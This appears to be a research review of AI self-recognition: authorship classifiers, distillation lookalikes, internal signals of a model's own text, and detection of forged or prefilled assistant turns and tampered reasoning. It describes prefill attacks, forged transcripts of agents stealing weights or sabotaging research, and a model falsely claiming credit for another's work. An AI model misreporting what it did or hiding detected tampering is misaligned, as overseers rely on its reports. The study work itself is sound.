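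Such classifiers have trouble when the models change. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built one, ATLAS, to cope better. They started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained five add-ons for it, one each on texts by GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. With the Claude add-on, for example, the model predicts the next token as though Claude were writing. ATLAS runs a text through all five and compares the probabilities they give each token. In its simplest form, the score of family k on a token is

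score(k) = product over every other family j of min(p(k) / p(j), 1)

where p(k) is the probability that the add-on for family k gave the token. If there were only two families, and the Claude add-on gave a token 40% and the GPT add-on 10%, Claude would score 1 and GPT 0.25. A family's score on a token always lies between 0 and 1, so one very unexpected word can't decide the result. ATLAS averages the scores over the whole text and picks the family with the highest average.

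Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on one version of each family, in four genres, and then changed the conditions. Guessing would give 20%.

| Texts to classify | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Same genres, same versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New genres, same versions | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Same genres, newer versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New genres, newer versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

New model versions reduced accuracy far more than new genres did. When both changed, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini texts and 24.2% of GPT texts to Claude, while it still recognized over 92% of Claude's own. A "Claude" label from such a classifier is therefore much less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests, and its makers would have to retrain it as new models come out.

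Fable 5.2's much higher score of 99.8% can't be compared directly with these results because the two experiments differ too much. Ko and colleagues used texts of 90 to 220 words without headings or lists, which contain far fewer clues. But their task was easier in one way, because ATLAS had only five families to choose from.

### Lookalikes

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to predict the teacher's text token by token, so it picks up phrasing and punctuation along with the content. Style may account for much of the student's improvement. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites a finding by Lippmann and Yang that smaller models improve through distillation largely by copying the teacher's style, and less by learning to reason as it does.

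Some habits that student models can copy are conspicuous. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B used numbered step headings in all 200 answers examined, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. A developer can suppress such habits with a customized prompt when collecting answers for training, so their absence from a student model's writing does not rule out distillation.

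Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the disputed cases involve competitors. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026. According to CyberScoop, Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

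Kimi K3 writes much like Claude. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI). Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot, Kimi's developer, for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6, but for none by the next release, Kimi K3.

A more innocent explanation is that a model answers "Claude" whenever it doesn't recognize the author, and this probably does happen. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed about 90% of texts by an older Kimi K2 to Claude, but cited few features typical of Claude. They found many more of these features in Kimi K3's texts, such as dry wit.

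Desai and colleagues also checked the resemblance without asking a model, by comparing how often two writers used 150 common words and 16 features of punctuation and layout. On this measure, two random halves of one writer's texts were about 0.2 apart. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were between 0.21 and 0.24 from the nearest Claude model, while earlier models from their labs were at least 0.27 from any Claude, GPT or Gemini model. Kimi K3 therefore differs from a Claude model hardly more than two halves of one writer's texts differ from each other. Recent models from several labs share a dense style, which accounts for about half of Kimi K3's shift toward Claude and less than a third of GLM-5.3's.

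Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS with only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates and tested it on six public models whose makers state which teacher they used. It identified the right teacher for all six, attributing between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to that teacher. It also attributed 85% of the texts from each of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 to Claude. The Kimi K2.6 result is compatible with Fable 5.2's success at naming Moonshot as that model's developer, because Moonshot was not among the candidates. Kimi K2.6's texts can resemble Claude's more than GPT's or Gemini's and still have recognizable features of their own.

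None of this proves how Moonshot or Zhipu trained their models, since a model can also pick up Claude's style from text on the web. Whatever the cause, text can have Claude's style without coming from Claude, so a verdict of "Anthropic" is evidence about style and only indirectly about source. Someone who wanted to blame Claude for a text could generate it with Kimi K3, and all three of the best judges would probably agree that Claude wrote it. Anthropic could also dispute a correct attribution to Claude by pointing to the other models that write like it.

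Deliberate imitation can also fool a model that is good at recognizing authors, and the knowledge that lets the model recognize a writer also helps it forge that writer's work. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then asked Opus 5.5 who had written them. For 45% of the 166 users it knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of the two forgeries to the imitated user. It never did so for users it neither knew nor had identified.

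## How a model registers its own text internally

Researchers who have a model's weights can measure what happens inside it as it reads a text, regardless of what it says about that text. They have found that a chat model's predictions are more confident when it continues its own words than when it continues someone else's. But when asked whether it wrote those words, the model relies at least partly on other information, so its answer can differ from this internal signal.

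### From surprisal to entropy

The tokens in a model's own reply are on average as surprising as its predicted probabilities imply, while text by another author usually contains some that are more surprising. The model's activations, the vectors its blocks compute for each token, encode how surprising the latest token was, and this affects how widely the model spreads its probability over the next one.

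Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this effect in Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. They fixed a context, recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction, appended one token and recorded the entropy H′ of the prediction that followed. They repeated this with tokens of 20 different ranks, from the model's favorite to much less likely ones. Everything before the token stayed the same, so only the token could explain the differences in H′. The results lay roughly on a straight line:

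(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here the left side is the relative change in entropy, S is the surprisal of the appended token, and (S − H) / H is the fraction by which S exceeds the expected surprisal, H. The number a is how strongly entropy responds to excess surprisal, and β is the relative change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

The value of a was similar in three cases: the chat model about to reply in a chat, the same model reading web text without chat formatting, and the base model reading web text. β was strongly negative in the first case and close to zero in the other two.

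To illustrate with invented values, suppose that H is 1 nat, a is 0.3 and β is −0.2 in a chat. A token to which the model gave a probability of 61% has a surprisal of 0.5, so the relative change is 0.3 × (0.5 − 1) / 1 − 0.2 = −0.35, and the entropy falls to 0.65. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Appended token (illustrative) | Surprisal | Next entropy in a chat (β = −0.2) | Next entropy in plain text (β = 0) |
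|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, 61% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| As expected, 37% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Unlikely, 5% | 3.0 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

In a chat, then, even a token of ordinary surprisal makes the model more confident, while an unlikely one makes it less confident. The chat measurements cover only the start of replies to 20 short prompts, so applying the formula repeatedly over a long reply would be wrong.

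The researchers also tested whether the internal record of surprisal causes the change in entropy. They used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Steering toward high surprisal raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering toward low surprisal reduced it. The activations also record entropy itself, but steering along that record over a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy in chats by only 0.04.

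### More confidence in its own replies

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy was three to four times lower when chat models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. A drop from 1.2 nats to 0.3, for instance, is like choosing among 1.3 equally likely tokens instead of 3.3. In a comparison of five models, the difference appeared across model families and grew with model size. Base models did not show this kind of recognition.

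Chat models are confident in general, which could explain part of this. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that the training that turns a base model into an assistant sharply narrows the choice of tokens early in a reply, and that the choice usually narrows further as the reply goes on. But general confidence cannot explain why the same model is less certain after another author's text. Unfamiliar text may be harder to continue, so a difference in entropy doesn't show that the model has judged who wrote the text. What the researchers call implicit recognition means only that the model's predictions depend on whether the text is its own.

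They traced the effect's origin using OLMo-3, an open model with published copies from successive stages of its training. Two stages were enough to produce some of it: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This surprised the researchers because the model doesn't train on its own fresh replies in either stage. They suggest a feedback loop in which training makes the model more confident in replies written in the assistant's format, so fewer tokens are unexpected, which increases its confidence further. Reinforcement learning, in which the model does train on its own fresh replies, may add a different form of recognition.

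All the models in these experiments are open and much less capable than the current best models, and some of the experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts were simple questions, such as how vaccines work. Today's models often work as agents, where their own text alternates with search results, files and the output of other programs. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not know how the entropy signal behaves in that setting.

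### Intentions stored while reading the prompt

When a user asks a chat model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the model has largely settled on a food before it writes the first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey collected 50 replies to each of eight such prompts, on subjects including food, sports and philosophers. The chat version of Llama-3.1-70B chose the same topic far more often than the base version.

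They then inserted an opening such as "Haggis is", which the model had written when asked to describe haggis. The opening fits that specific request but usually conflicts with the food the model had settled on after the open prompt. In all eight subjects, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open prompt. The inserted words were the same in both cases, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the difference. The open prompt also leaves more choices, which could raise entropy, but the base model's entropy was lower there, probably because the inserted topic narrowed an open question.

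To study what the model says about the origin of its text, the researchers told it there was a 50% chance they had written the beginning of its reply. It had to answer the question and then say whether the beginning was prefilled. The researchers suspected that the model compares the reply with an intention stored in the key and value vectors for the user's words, so they replaced those vectors.

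In one version, the model freely chose a food and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then swapped in the vectors from the request to describe haggis. The reply's words were unchanged, but the stored intention no longer matched them, and the model now reported a prefill. This worked in all eight subjects at some moment of the swap, but not at every moment.

In the opposite version, the researchers inserted an opening that the model detected, then swapped in the matching intention. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had prefilled its reply before the swap. Afterwards, the probability was below 1% in four topics and 16% for chemical elements.

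The swap could change the verdict even after the reply was finished, so the model apparently makes the comparison when asked rather than as it writes. The researchers also split the effect of the swap into a part along the model's entropy and surprisal directions and a remainder. The entropy and surprisal part did not change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the full change.

These experiments all concern the choice of a topic, so they do not show how the model would judge an inserted passage about the same food it had in mind. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper on Claude, also suggests that the models, particularly Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, check text against their earlier intentions.

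### Why the signal and the answer can disagree

If a model's stated verdict depends on its stored intention and its entropy depends partly on surprisal, either can change without the other. An inserted opening on the intended topic but in an odd style might raise the model's entropy without making it report a prefill. The late swap changes the verdict after the reply has been written, when the entropy at each step is already fixed.

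The same gap exists for texts that a user pastes into a chat. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared the model's judgments with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's tokens are on average. On one set of texts, which continued passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act, Llama 3 8B's continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs, so picking the text with the lower perplexity would almost always have been right. Yet across all their comparisons, the correlation between perplexity and the model's choices never exceeded 0.16, and the model usually did worse than this rule.

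If a model recognized its own text by predictability alone, it would also claim to have written well-known texts. Asvin G. (2026) reports in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* that Llama-3.1-70B almost never claims to have written famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it predicts them with very low entropy.

Surprisal is also much less useful without the original prompt. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had small open models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They then measured how often a score ranked a model's own summary above a human one, with 50% as chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate using perplexity was 99.2% when the model also saw the prompt, but 47.9% when it saw only the summary. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations still reached 99.2% without the prompt. Because people wrote all the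 other summaries, the classifier may have learned only to tell machine text from human text.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, offer another explanation for the gap between a model's internal representations and its answers. When they showed Qwen3-8B single texts and asked whether it had written them, it was right only 39% of the time on average. But its internal vectors for its own texts, ChatGPT's texts and human texts formed fairly separate groups. They argue that the information is lost in the last step, when the model converts its final vector into token probabilities. Their method identifies the author from the final vector and then edits that vector toward the correct answer, which raised accuracy to 83%.

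This shows that the vectors contain enough information for a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell the groups apart, but not that the model encodes which group comes from its own texts. The last step could easily pass on a clear yes or no, so it is more likely that Qwen never turned the differences in style into a yes-or-no judgement.

### The "self" direction

Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations that controls what the model says about authorship. To find it, they took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, where the model had correctly identified who wrote each. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two texts in each pair, measured just before it answered, and removed the parts that merely reflected a preference for answering "yes", "A" or "I".

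Adding this direction at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32 could make the model claim it had written every text it saw, and subtracting the direction could make it deny writing any of them. The model normally guessed that a journalist had written a news report about election lawsuits, but when the researchers strengthened the direction, it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the direction entirely lowered the probability that the model would claim a text as its own from about 50% to under 30%.

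The effect was fairly specific to authorship. In an unrelated yes-or-no task, strengthening the direction at layer 16 changed nothing, although weakening it had a modest effect. The researchers also added the direction only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the model's answer. This still changed the model's judgments. When the model was shown two texts, the change could affect which one it picked, which a greater tendency to say yes cannot explain.

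Even so, the direction seems to control the model's answer about authorship more than it provides the evidence for that answer. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed it from the texts themselves, the model became less sure of the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no consistent effect. The texts that activated it most strongly were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. Training encourages chat models to give cheerful answers rather than unpleasant ones, so the direction may partly represent how a good assistant sounds.

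Steering entropy can also change whether the larger Llama-3.1-70B claims to have written a text. Asvin G. showed the model 20 of its own summaries and 20 by people. Without steering, the average probability it gave to having written them was 85% for its own and 16% for the human ones. Steering the early layers strongly toward low entropy raised both figures to about 99%, and steering toward high entropy cut both to about 5%, so in either case the model could no longer tell the two kinds apart. Most of the effect came from steering the instructions before the summary. When the steering covered only the summary's tokens, the model never claimed the human texts.

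This complicates the idea of two separate routes. The entropy and surprisal directions had no effect on the verdict about a prefilled reply, but a closely related direction strongly affects the verdict about a pasted summary. However, the model has an earlier intention to compare with the text only in the first task. The evidence for a separate route therefore applies to replies within a conversation and may not extend to texts without a history.

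### The assistant as a point of comparison

Developers train a chat model mainly to speak as one character, the helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines the assistant. If so, a model asked whether it wrote a text may instead judge whether the assistant would have written it.

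Asvin G. had Llama-3.1-70B summarize 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, then judge whether it had written the summaries, both as the ordinary assistant and in each role. As the assistant, it gave an average probability of 89% that it had written the librarian's summaries but only 5% for the pirate's, although the same weights produced both. Its denial of the pirate's summaries is false if "own" means from the same model version, but correct if it means from the same persona.

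For each role, Asvin G. took the model's entropy when it read the text as the assistant and subtracted its entropy when it read the text in the role that wrote it. The larger this difference, the less often the assistant claimed the text (r = −0.81).

The roles followed a different pattern. When playing the pirate, the model gave a 97% probability that it had written the dragon's summaries, but when playing the dragon, it gave only 30% for the pirate's. For roles unlike the assistant, the best predictor of these probabilities was how much lower the model's entropy was when it read the text in its current role than when it read the same text as the assistant. Asvin G. also tried 22 other personas as the baseline instead of the assistant. The assistant was among the three best baselines for seven of the eight most distinctive roles.

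He suggests that the model treats the assistant as the main alternative author, so the pirate's claims effectively depend on whether a text suits a pirate better than an assistant. The evidence for this is mostly correlational. When a rule based on this idea was tested on roles left out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with their claims, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The rule also doesn't work for roles that resemble the assistant, such as the librarian and the professor.

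Other research supports the assistant's special position but doesn't directly address authorship. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of three open models when they answered normally and when they played characters from a list of 275. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the assistant. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to identify as someone else. Emotional conversations and pressure to reflect on their own workings also moved them away from the assistant, even without steering. Repeatedly asking a model whether it meant what it wrote could have the same effect, which would make its later answers less reliable.

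A model also seems to retain more of the assistant when it plays a character, such as a villain, than when it writes a story about one. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-3-4B into features that each tend to represent one recognizable concept or habit. Across three layers, the assistant shared 98 features with the roles it played but only 12 with story writing. Gemma-3-4B is a very small model, though the researchers confirmed their main findings on Llama-3.1-8B.

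### Marking a turn as the model's own

Labeling text as the assistant's can also change a model's internal activations. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same short text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the activations in 25 open models. These included recent models such as Qwen3.8-27B, so this evidence is more current than most. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant version were clearly distinct from those for the other two. The models' next-token predictions also differed more between the assistant and user versions than between the user and system versions.

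Only seven of the 13 models with the internal mark could say that a message was their own, even by the lenient standard of answering "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for others. None of the 12 models without the mark met this standard. Qwen3.8-27B met it easily, answering "you" with a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for the rest.

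Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the models that had passed. When they gave an assistant message the mark of a user message, the models claimed it as their own at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made every model more likely to claim a user message, though the effect varied widely in size. Neither edit impaired the models' ability to report the last number in the message or to multiply two numbers.

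The edits also changed behavior when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of a message announced that they had chosen a secret number. A model should wait for a guess if it treats the message as its own, and start guessing if it attributes the message to the user. In the models that could play the game, editing the mark shifted which role they took.

Small formatting details can determine whether the mark appears. Qwen's software normally puts an empty space for reasoning into earlier assistant messages. Without it, and with reasoning turned off, the model's probability of claiming its messages as its own fell from 79% to 10%. Training evidently also matters, since two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture had no mark.

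*Slot Machines* (2026) examined how models store facts about several people in one conversation. It found that the models represented facts the user or assistant stated about themselves in mostly the same way as facts about anyone else. A model could still register which turns are its own, because that doesn't require storing facts about itself separately.

The mark is not evidence that the model generated the text, because the researchers wrote the messages and changed only the labels. An inserted assistant turn would receive the same mark as a genuine one. To detect the insertion, the model would need other evidence, such as a conflict between the inserted text and the intention it had stored while reading the user's request.

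## Detecting forged turns in a conversation

A few models can tell forged assistant turns from genuine ones much better than chance when asked directly. They still miss many forgeries and almost never mention forgery unprompted.

Safety researchers have a practical reason to measure prefill awareness. They often test whether a model would continue a harmful plan by writing the plan's first steps into the model's earlier turns and watching what it does next. If the model recognizes that someone else wrote those steps, researchers can learn little from its good behavior about what it would do after taking them itself.

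### Forgeries about trivial preferences

Wang and colleagues needed forged turns that a model would have no reason to reject except that it hadn't written them. If an inserted turn describes a plan to steal data, a model may disown it because the plan is wrong. They therefore had GPT-5 write questions about everyday choices, such as between a wildflower garden and a manicured lawn, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a stable preference on 652 of them. Only eight models both accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

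The forged reasoning favored one option and stopped mid-sentence, so the model had to continue it. The forged openings were about 25 words long and also broke off. A forged earlier turn was a complete answer, and the user then asked for one final choice. When the researchers asked who had written the text, the model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

In the main version of the experiment, the tested model wrote the forged text itself, in a separate request that told it which option to argue for. Opus 4.5 was therefore supposed to disown text that was its own, if "own" means written by the same model version. The text was foreign only because the model probably would not have written it in that conversation. This makes the test harder than most real cases, where a person or another model would write the forgery.

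When the forgery opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for about 35% of forged reasoning, 35% of forged openings and 9% of forged earlier turns. It never disowned a genuine reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, detected 89% of forged reasoning and 66% of forged openings, with false alarms on at most 4% of genuine replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing. Each model answered a different set of questions because each had its own stable preferences, so small differences between models mean little. However, the different questions can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.

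### How much "me" and "not me" prove

Suppose that half of 1,000 assistant turns are forged and that a model catches 35% of the forgeries without any false alarms. It answers "not me" 175 times and is always right. It answers "me" 825 times, and 325 of those turns are forged. A "not me" is therefore conclusive, but a "me" lowers the chance of forgery only from 50% to 39%. In general,

P(forged | "me") = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

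where p is the share of turns that are forged, d is the share of forgeries the model detects and f is the share of genuine turns it wrongly disowns. For forged earlier turns, which Opus 4.5 detects only 9% of the time, a "me" lowers the chance from 50% to 48%, which is hardly worth asking for. Sonnet 4.5's figures for forged openings (66% detected, 2.6% false alarms) give a more useful "me", which lowers the chance to 26%. Its "not me" is slightly less reliable, at 96%.

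These results depend heavily on p. Forgery is presumably rare in ordinary use, so even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. If one turn in 1,000 is forged and the model wrongly disowns one genuine turn in 1,000, about three quarters of its "not me" answers will be false denials. A test with 652 questions could easily miss a false-alarm rate that low. Opus 4.5's perfect record therefore makes its "not me" strong evidence of forgery when there is already reason to suspect it, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

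Prompting also matters. Opus 4.5 did much better when Wang and colleagues let it reason before answering, or when they explained how prefilling works and listed signs to look for. Under the strongest prompting, it caught 95% of forged reasoning. For forged earlier turns, its balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70%. Detection fell for every kind of forgery when the question didn't mention tampering and asked only whether the model had written every word. This weakest version is close to what a user asks a chatbot with "Did you really write that?"

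Warning the model at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but it also increased how often Opus 4.5 departed from its genuine earlier answer, from 1% to 12% of cases.

Detection of tampering with real hidden reasoning could be much lower than 95%. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers write into the model's hidden reasoning, so they put the forged reasoning in the visible reply, behind a label that marks it as thinking. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned such a reply, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, usually this label, which it rarely writes in answer to casual questions. The label can't be the whole explanation, because the model seldom disowned genuine replies, and the published examples of those contain the label too.

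### Changing course without noticing

A model can also move back toward its usual answer after a forgery, which Wang and colleagues call resistance. In one case, the forged turn preferred upbeat pop as background music, and Opus 4.5 simply chose lo-fi beats when the user asked for a final answer. The two outcomes often came apart:

| Forged text opposing Opus 4.5's preference | Model disowned the text | Disowned it but followed it | Reverted without disowning it |
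|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

After a forged opening, a model can write several paragraphs in favor of an option and report only afterwards, when asked, that someone else began the answer. When complete earlier turns were forged, the model kept to the forged answer in about two thirds of cases, and when it reverted, it usually still claimed the forged answer as its own. Across all models and kinds of forgery, the correlation between detecting a forgery and resisting it was only 0.08.

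Detection and resistance depend on different features of the text. To test this, the researchers had four other models reword the forgeries without changing the arguments. For Opus 4.5, the rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, enough to raise a rate of 35% to about 70%, and had almost no effect on resistance. Turning the argument against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 but those of detection by only 1.7. The other two Claude models tested also detected foreign style well. Gemini 3 Flash did not respond to style, but was more likely to disown a text when it disagreed with the conclusion.

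Claude models relied heavily on style to detect forgeries. When the forged text imitated the model's genuine replies, Opus 4.5 caught 6% of forged reasoning and none of the other forgeries, and Sonnet 4.5's detection of forged reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Wang and colleagues also tried absurd styles. Sonnet 4.5 disowned 99.7% of forgeries in pirate dialect, while DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 of them as its own. The researchers suggest that models with low scores would detect forgeries if the style were different enough from their own. This fits Gemma 3 27B, which missed 99% of forgeries in all capitals but caught 96% of those in internet baby talk. It barely fits DeepSeek V3, which caught only 7.5% even of the baby talk.

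On serious questions, about ethics or an AI's desire for power, Opus 4.5 abandoned forged reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 49% on trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting that reasoning fell from 67% on trivial questions to 53% on serious ones. When it changed course, it objected that the question was loaded or apologized for overthinking. It attributed the inserted text to someone else in essentially none of those 493 replies. So even when a model firmly rejects an earlier statement, an observer can't conclude that the model thinks the statement was forged.

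### Long transcripts and misleading clues

Wang and colleagues tested models on 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying out its own weights or sabotaging research. They gave each model the beginning of a transcript as its own history, let it continue, and then asked who had produced the earlier turns. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts.

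The 88% score could reflect either recognition of forgeries or a refusal to be associated with the behavior, because the experiment had no control group. A model that disowned every bad action, including its own, would score 100%. A control would have required genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 committing the same kinds of misconduct, which are hard to obtain.

For harmless work, genuine transcripts are easy to produce. The researchers had six models fix real software bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench, carry out simulated office tasks as agents and chat about everyday subjects. Each model then judged transcripts by itself and by others, with four versions of the question. The table gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across the four versions:

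| Model | Software bugs | Agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52–80% | 50–73% | 51–55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53–86% | 46–75% | 49–59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67–81% | 49–67% | 42–55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41–58% | 50–78% | 54–74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–57% | 47–53% | 50–51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48–52% | 50–52% | 44–61% |

Opus 4.5 did well on software and near chance on chats, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A general sense of authorship should not depend so much on the task. The Claude models also had an easier test, because the researchers excluded other Claude models' transcripts when a Claude model was the judge.

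In one analysis of the software transcripts, Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of the bugs it had fixed itself. Counting only forged transcripts would therefore make its detection look nearly perfect. When the question explained prefilling in detail, its balanced accuracy reached 86%, so it must have claimed at least 72% of its own transcripts. It could evidently distinguish many of them, even though it denied writing nearly every transcript under other wordings.

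GPT-5.2 and Gemini models claimed to have written transcripts that ended with a working fix more often than those that ended in failure. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it could not have. Wang and colleagues suggest that such answers mix up authorship with responsibility or credit. A model that expects to succeed might also treat success as evidence that it did the work, much as weaker models in the paired tests claimed the better text.

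The researchers' software accidentally added another misleading clue. When it reloaded saved replies by GPT-5.2, it attached a hidden tag containing a coded message identifier. The judging model received the tag, but people using the usual transcript viewer could not see it. Opus 4.5 correctly disowned one transcript on the grounds that it would not put hidden tracking data into a message to a user. Removing the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points on chats. On the software transcripts, the answers shifted about 9 points in the opposite direction, but this may be noise because the comparison had only 47 transcripts on each side.

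Using the tag was reasonable, because it showed that something had happened to the text. But the tag would also appear on genuine turns that had passed through the same software, and it would be missing from a forgery made another way. A researcher who had not looked at the raw requests would have mistaken an artifact of file storage for self-recognition.

### The same conversations for fourteen models

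Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations from two public collections to make the models easier to compare. They either left one assistant turn unchanged or replaced it with text from another source, usually a different model. Each model judged 2,772 versions, estimating the probability that someone had inserted or edited the turn.

They scored the answers with AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a model gives a higher probability of tampering to a randomly chosen replaced turn than to a randomly chosen original, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Giving every turn a high probability of tampering doesn't raise a model's score, because only the order of the probabilities counts. But anyone who wants a verdict of "forged" or "genuine" still has to choose a threshold.

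Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76 and Opus 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.59. Three older OpenAI models scored below chance, with GPT-4.1 Mini the lowest at 0.34, which means they rated the replaced turns as less suspicious than the originals. This may be because the replacements sounded more like a modern chatbot. In one casual conversation about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, GPT-4o-mini gave a formal, bulleted replacement that it had written itself only a 10% probability of being foreign.

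The test measures something narrower than prefill awareness as defined earlier. The original turns came from the public collections, so none of the 14 models was asked about its own replies. A model could do well by noticing that one turn differed in style from the rest, as a human editor might. Which model had written the replacement also mattered little for a given judge, which suggests that the judges noticed a mismatch within the conversation rather than recognizing particular authors.

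### Detection without a prompt

All of these results come from direct questions. When Wang and colleagues asked the 14 models only to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned it at all. In one case, a forged turn contained a boast about committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 replied that it would not say the things attributed to it.

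Models failed to mention even forgeries they could easily detect. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced one assistant turn with an irrelevant passage about a software tool called LangChain. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4 answered with certainty that the passage did not belong, but when asked to continue the conversation, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the passage. A user who saw only that reply could not tell that the model was able to identify the forgery.

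*Prefill awareness*, an earlier account by four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), called the ability inconsistent across models, shallow and rarely spontaneous. The later experiments used better controls but support the same description.

The newest models in these experiments are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which are several releases old. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 may well detect more forgeries, because they are very good at recognizing a lab's style, which was the main clue for Claude models. Outside researchers cannot repeat the whole experiment on them, because Claude models after version 4.5 do not accept requests to continue a response that someone else has started. Researchers can still forge earlier turns, which were the hardest forgeries for Opus 4.5 to detect.

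### Tampering with the model's reasoning

Many models reason at length before they answer, and changing that reasoning can change the answer. In *Process or Result?* (2025), a model could multiply two numbers correctly, but when someone changed one digit of the product in its earlier reasoning, it repeated the correct steps and then gave the wrong product. By contrast, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* found that open models generally recover from changes to their reasoning, and that larger ones recover better. A model can correct an error without recognizing that someone else introduced it, so this too is closer to resistance than to detection.

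In November 2025, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues published an informal report, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, on whether models notice edits to their chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning. They edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. The models rarely remarked on the edits, although they were more likely to notice ones that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

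In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed this up with four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. The models worked on difficult science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. The researchers changed the reasoning in half the cases, for example by deleting the second half, inserting an irrelevant sentence or replacing all of it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. They told the models that someone might have made changes, because without this warning accuracy was at chance.

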